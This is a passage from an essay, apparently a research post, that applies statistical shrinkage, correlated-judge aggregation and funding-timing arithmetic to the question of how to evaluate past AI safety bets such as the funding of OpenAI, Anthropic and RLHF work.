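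Real early verdicts are probably closer to the noisy column. The correlation of 0.355 between LessWrong's early and later votes would imply a weight of about 0.13 on the early vote if the later vote were exactly right, and about 0.36 if both votes were equally noisy.

### Praise and blame shrink toward the prior

Holden Karnofsky applied the same formula to charities in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), years before he joined OpenAI's board. He wrote it for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, which had asked Dario Amodei to work out the mathematics.

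Karnofsky explained the idea with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scored about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored about 4.70. The noisy verdict in the table is like a single review mixed with four average ones.

This discount applies to both early praise and early blame. Someone who dismisses Shah's praise of the 2020 summarisation paper because it came early, but accepts early warnings about RLHF in full, needs a separate reason to think the warnings were less noisy.

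Discounted verdicts shrink toward the *prior*, which is what a reader expected before hearing the verdict. The prior need not be 0. Suppose an optimist expects safety bets to be worth +0.5 on average and a pessimist expects −0.5. Both hear the noisy judge's verdict of −1. The optimist's estimate falls to +0.2 (0.2 × −1 + 0.8 × 0.5), so she still thinks the bet helped. The pessimist's falls to −0.6. Their disagreement shrinks only from 1 point to 0.8, although both have used the evidence correctly.

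Choosing the prior is harder for a safety bet than for a beer. BeerAdvocate could look up the average rating of all its beers, but GiveWell did not know whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. Likewise, one could compare Anthropic with other AI start-ups, other safety organizations, or companies whose founders promised to behave better than their rivals, and these groups have very different records.

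The bell curve can also mislead because it makes enormous effects almost impossible, and the founding of OpenAI clearly mattered far more than a typical grant. It is more sensible to shrink estimates of an effect's size on a logarithmic scale. If an early verdict puts a bet at 100 times the importance of a typical one, a weight of 0.2 reduces that to about 2.5 times (100^0.2), and a weight of 0.8 reduces it to about 40 times.

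Shrinkage matters most for the most discussed bets, because their verdicts tend to be the most extreme. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for this effect. When equally good options each get a noisy score, the highest score will on average be too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and by about two with 30. For our noisy judge, the most praised of 30 equally good bets would look about 4 points better than it was, and the most condemned about 4 points worse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that people who never calculate anything have the same problem, since they also compare uncertain options and pick the one that looks best.

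Muehlhauser called the remedy "rather straightforward". Karnofsky thought people could rarely make the adjustment reasonably through explicit calculation, and that most who tried adjusted far too little. Karnofsky's caution seems right for safety bets, because nobody knows t or s. The formula can show that a reader is treating praise and blame differently, but it cannot produce a trustworthy score for Anthropic.

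### Ten judges who share one mistake

A reader who distrusts one verdict will naturally look for more. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a part that all of them share, with variance c² (the square of its standard deviation), and a part of the judge's own, with variance u². The average of n judges then has:

variance of error = c² + u² / n

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. In the next table, each judge's total variance is still 4, but in the middle row 80 percent of that variance is shared among the judges.

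| Who gives the verdict | Variance of error | Weight | Chance the bet was good after an average verdict of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 4 | 0.20 | 41 percent |
| Ten judges with mostly shared errors | 3.28 | 0.23 | 39 percent |
| Ten judges with separate errors | 0.4 | 0.71 | 9 percent |

For example, ten researchers in 2018 might all have praised RLHF because they expected debate to work soon on small language models. All ten opinions would then have depended on the same wrong guess.

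Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller group of independent ones. When every pair of judges has the same correlation, ρ, between their errors, the size of that smaller group is:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

However many judges one adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

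In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to AI models, which developers often use to grade other models' work. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

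Choosing judges with different backgrounds helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and at 0.34 between models from different families.

Nobody has measured these correlations for people who judge AI safety work. But many of them have shared employers, funders, friends and an online forum, and two of the advisers Open Philanthropy relied on in 2017 worked at the organization it was about to fund. Another opinion from the same group would add little. A historian of technology or an engineer from another dangerous industry might improve the average more, even if they knew less about AI.

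Suppose a reader cannot tell how much the judges have in common. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) show in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that, for a choice between two actions when the world can be in one of two states, the rule that does best in the worst case is to follow the best single source and ignore the others. That rule is too cautious for somebody who knows that two judges used different evidence. It also requires knowing which judge is best, and Kohli could identify the best model only because there was an answer key.

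### When a verdict already allows for doubt

A careful judge may have already discounted her verdict before publishing it. Suppose her first impression of a bet is −1, but she remembers how often such impressions are wrong and publishes −0.2. A reader who multiplies by 0.2 again gets −0.04, which corrects for the same unreliability twice and discards nearly everything she learned.

Discounting twice is a mistake because a rational estimate doesn't move in a predictable direction. As *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* explains, a person's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. If a funder gives a project a 60 percent chance of being good, but expects to say 40 percent on average after a review, she should say 40 percent now. The essay also argues against extrapolating from past changes. If someone's opinion of OpenAI fell in 2023 and again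 in 2024, her current opinion already includes both falls, so the trend alone is no reason to lower it further.

People can still sometimes predict which way a belief will probably move. Joe Carlsmith (2023), a philosopher writing about how people's views of AI risk change, calls it a common misconception that this is ruled out. Suppose a funder gives a long shot a 10 percent chance of success and will eventually learn the result. Nine times out of ten her estimate will fall by 10 percentage points, and one time in ten it will rise by 90. These movements cancel out on average (0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90), but a fall is much more likely. Even a sensible supporter of MIRI's research should therefore have expected its reputation to decline slowly, and the decline does not show that her original estimate was too high.

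The same principle gives a rough test for overreaction. If someone starts with a probability p that a bet was good and eventually learns the truth, the squares of all the changes in her probability should add up to p × (1 − p) on average. Starting from 50 percent, that is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50 percent to 80, down to 30 and back to 80 has already reached 0.59 (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.5²). This could happen once to a reasonable person who sees surprising evidence, but a commentator whose opinions regularly swing this much is giving each piece of news too much weight.

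The philosopher Kevin Dorst has argued that even rational beliefs can drift predictably when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know what one should conclude from it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes his argument and describes his example of a man about to become politically opinionated. The man has noticed that nearly everyone ends up accepting both of two unrelated claims or rejecting both. He can therefore predict that he will come to see the claims as connected, although he doesn't now.

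Evidence about safety bets is ambiguous in this sense, and a new employee of an AI company might predict a similar change in herself. But if she expects to think better of the company after a year there, whatever it does, that expectation is a reason to distrust her later opinion. Wei Dai applied the same reasoning when he declined to buy shares in Anthropic, partly because they would give him a motive to approve of it.

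GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that an adjusted estimate can still need a further discount. If two estimates are equal but one rests on shakier reasoning, it argues, the shakier one should get less weight, even if its maker has tried to allow for the uncertainty. This is reasonable if the adjustment was probably too small. Suppose a judge believes her errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, but it is really 2. She will adjust an impression of −1 to −0.8, and a reader should cut that to −0.2. The reader is only completing the judge's adjustment, so if she had already published −0.2, no further cut would be justified. If judges published their first impressions as well as their adjusted estimates, readers would not have to guess how much the judges had adjusted.

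### Renew now or wait three years?

A funder cannot always wait for a better verdict. Suppose a project does either 10 units of good a year or 10 units of harm, compared with the best other use of the money. After a favourable but noisy early verdict, there is a 60 percent chance that the project is good, so its expected value is 2 units a year. The funder will know for certain in three years, but the work stops mattering when transformative AI arrives.

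If she commits to the project permanently, she expects 2 units for every remaining year. If she pays nothing for three years and then funds the project only if it is good, she expects 6 units for each year after the third (0.6 × 10). She could also renew for three years and then decide again.

| Years until transformative AI | Commit permanently | Wait, then decide | Renew for three years, then decide |
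|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 42 | 48 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Better evidence helps only if it arrives early enough to change what somebody does. With ten years left, waiting for it is worth more than twice as much as committing now. With fewer than four and a half years left, waiting is worth less than committing, and with three, the answer comes too late to use.

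The example makes waiting look better than it is, because real reviews are never certain. If the later review is right only 80 percent of the time, waiting gives 4 units a year after the third year instead of 6, and it beats a permanent commitment only if more than six years remain. Some of the MIRI researchers whose median forecast for human-level AI was 2032 would already consider that too long. Waiting can also end the work being judged, since a small research group that goes three years without money will probably lose its staff.

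A short renewal does at least as well as the other choices in every row, so funders should usually prefer it when the early verdict is mildly favourable. If the verdict is mildly unfavourable, a short renewal loses something on average, and it makes sense only if the project's own work will produce useful evidence and enough time remains to act on it.

But a short renewal works as a safeguard only if the funder can stop the project by ending its support. By 2020, Open Philanthropy could not have stopped OpenAI by ending its payments. For a project that will continue without its first funder, the choice is between the first two columns, so the possible harm deserves more attention before the first payment than it would for a paper or a course.

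A judge can still publish a verdict before the evidence is good, along with the probability that it is right and what would change it. The funder can then decide how long to wait.

### What could make verdicts better

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes that people who make complicated decisions state the beliefs those decisions depend on. If one of these beliefs turns out to be false, they should admit it or announce that their reasons have changed. He wants individuals to do this under their own names, because nobody feels responsible for a group's statement. He does not want a central body to pass judgment, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough.

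This would stop people from changing the question once they had seen the answer, though it would not make early verdicts less noisy. It works only if events could show the belief to be wrong. Ngo offers one of his own beliefs, that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity, but he could hold it through almost any series of events. Christiano's expectation that debate would become interesting at a particular model size was much more useful, because he could see that he had been wrong and say by how much.

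Breaking a large claim into smaller ones with dates makes failure easier to recognise. A bet proposed in the discussion of Ngo's essay would be harder to judge. One commenter offered $90 against $10 that people would later agree that no technique of this era had come close to reliably detecting deception by AI models, with Ryan Greenblatt to settle the bet in 30 years. Another commenter was happy to bet on the same side, then reconsidered because the terms were "probably underdefined", and limited his stake to $180. Thirty years is far too long to guide anyone's work, and Greenblatt would have to decide what counts as "close to". A better claim would be that, by the end of 2028, a named method will catch at least 80 percent of the lies that outside testers plant in a new model's answers, with false alarms on no more than 5 percent of the honest ones.

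Funders could also set the dates of later reviews when they make a grant, and choose reviewers who had no part in the decision. Fixed dates prevent a funder from ending the evaluation just after good news, though the right dates differ from claim to claim. Each review should include a probability, so that later readers can see whether opinions drift in a predictable direction. For small grants, a full review might cost more than it is worth, but a fund could review a random sample and publish the results, good or bad.

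A more ambitious idea is to pay people after the results are known. According to Ngo, Jaan Tallinn did something like this when he gave money to some collaborators of Ben Hoffman, an early critic of OpenAI, in recognition of their past contributions. Paying later can reward work that the first judges underrated, and the payer has more evidence than a funder at the start. But researchers need an income in the meantime, and hindsight will distort the payer's judgment.

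Prizes also encourage reckless bets, because a prize cannot fall below zero. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. On average it does 5 units of harm, yet a $1 million prize for success gives the people considering it an expected gain of $500,000. One commenter suggested giving negative credit for harmful work, much as governments tax pollution. This would correct the incentive if someone could collect the penalty, but a failed research group rarely has the money to pay it. Prizes would also do little to encourage restraint because, the same commenter observed, "anyone can claim to have not done stuff".

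### Can anyone judge effects this large?

All these remedies assume that people can estimate what would have happened otherwise at least slightly better than chance. Ngo doubts they can do this for effects as large as speeding up the whole field of AI. He compares arguments for a small net benefit to a plan to keep investing in a stock-market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The plan could work in principle, but the investor has to predict other people whose decisions depend on hers, and her purchases make the bubble larger.

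Ngo prefers rules that avoid estimating counterfactuals. For instance, he suggests that people should choose as if they were deciding for many others like themselves, which he thinks would make them less willing to join a harmful organization in order to limit the damage. But a defender of safety-minded people working at AI companies imagined everyone who fears AI quitting at once, and concluded that they should stay because the remaining developers would be careless. Another commenter noticed that this argument used Ngo's rule to reach the opposite conclusion. The rule still requires a guess about a very large counterfactual, namely what would happen if everybody left.

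Lukas, who had argued with Tom about Anthropic, granted that people often rationalise, but saw no "great alternative" to trying. Ngo answered that people whose strategy had mostly advanced AI capabilities should find an alternative or go and sit on a beach. Lukas thought the field had done more good than harm by a good margin, so things would get worse if everyone quit. That reply is itself a verdict on past work. Sam Marks wanted an argument about his career that did not depend on assessing past alignment work, but could not find one that convinced him.

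Ngo's strongest point is about bias, which the weighting model leaves out because it treats errors as equally likely to be too high or too low. If people who want to work on exciting projects always overrate them, shrinkage alone will not correct the error. A reader who knows that a group's verdicts run 1 point too high can subtract 1 before shrinking them, so that praise of +1 becomes 0. But usually nobody knows the size of the bias. It then acts like an error shared by the whole group, and more opinions from the same people will not reduce it.

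The more one commenter worries about rationalisation, the more he wants people to use standard methods, such as ordinary economics, because others can check the work. Ngo instead puts more trust in the integrity of the person reasoning. The commenter thought at least one of them might be moving in exactly the wrong direction. Integrity is valuable, but outsiders find it harder to check than a calculation, and an honest person can still make the same mistake as all her colleagues.

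In the model, someone who refuses to judge large counterfactuals is treating s as very large. If s is 10 and t is 1, a verdict gets a weight of about 0.01, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Ngo is suspicious of anyone who speeds up AI to make it safer, which amounts to a prior below zero for all such projects. He may be right to start there, but this prior is a belief about what such projects usually do, and the only direct evidence for it comes from judging earlier ones.
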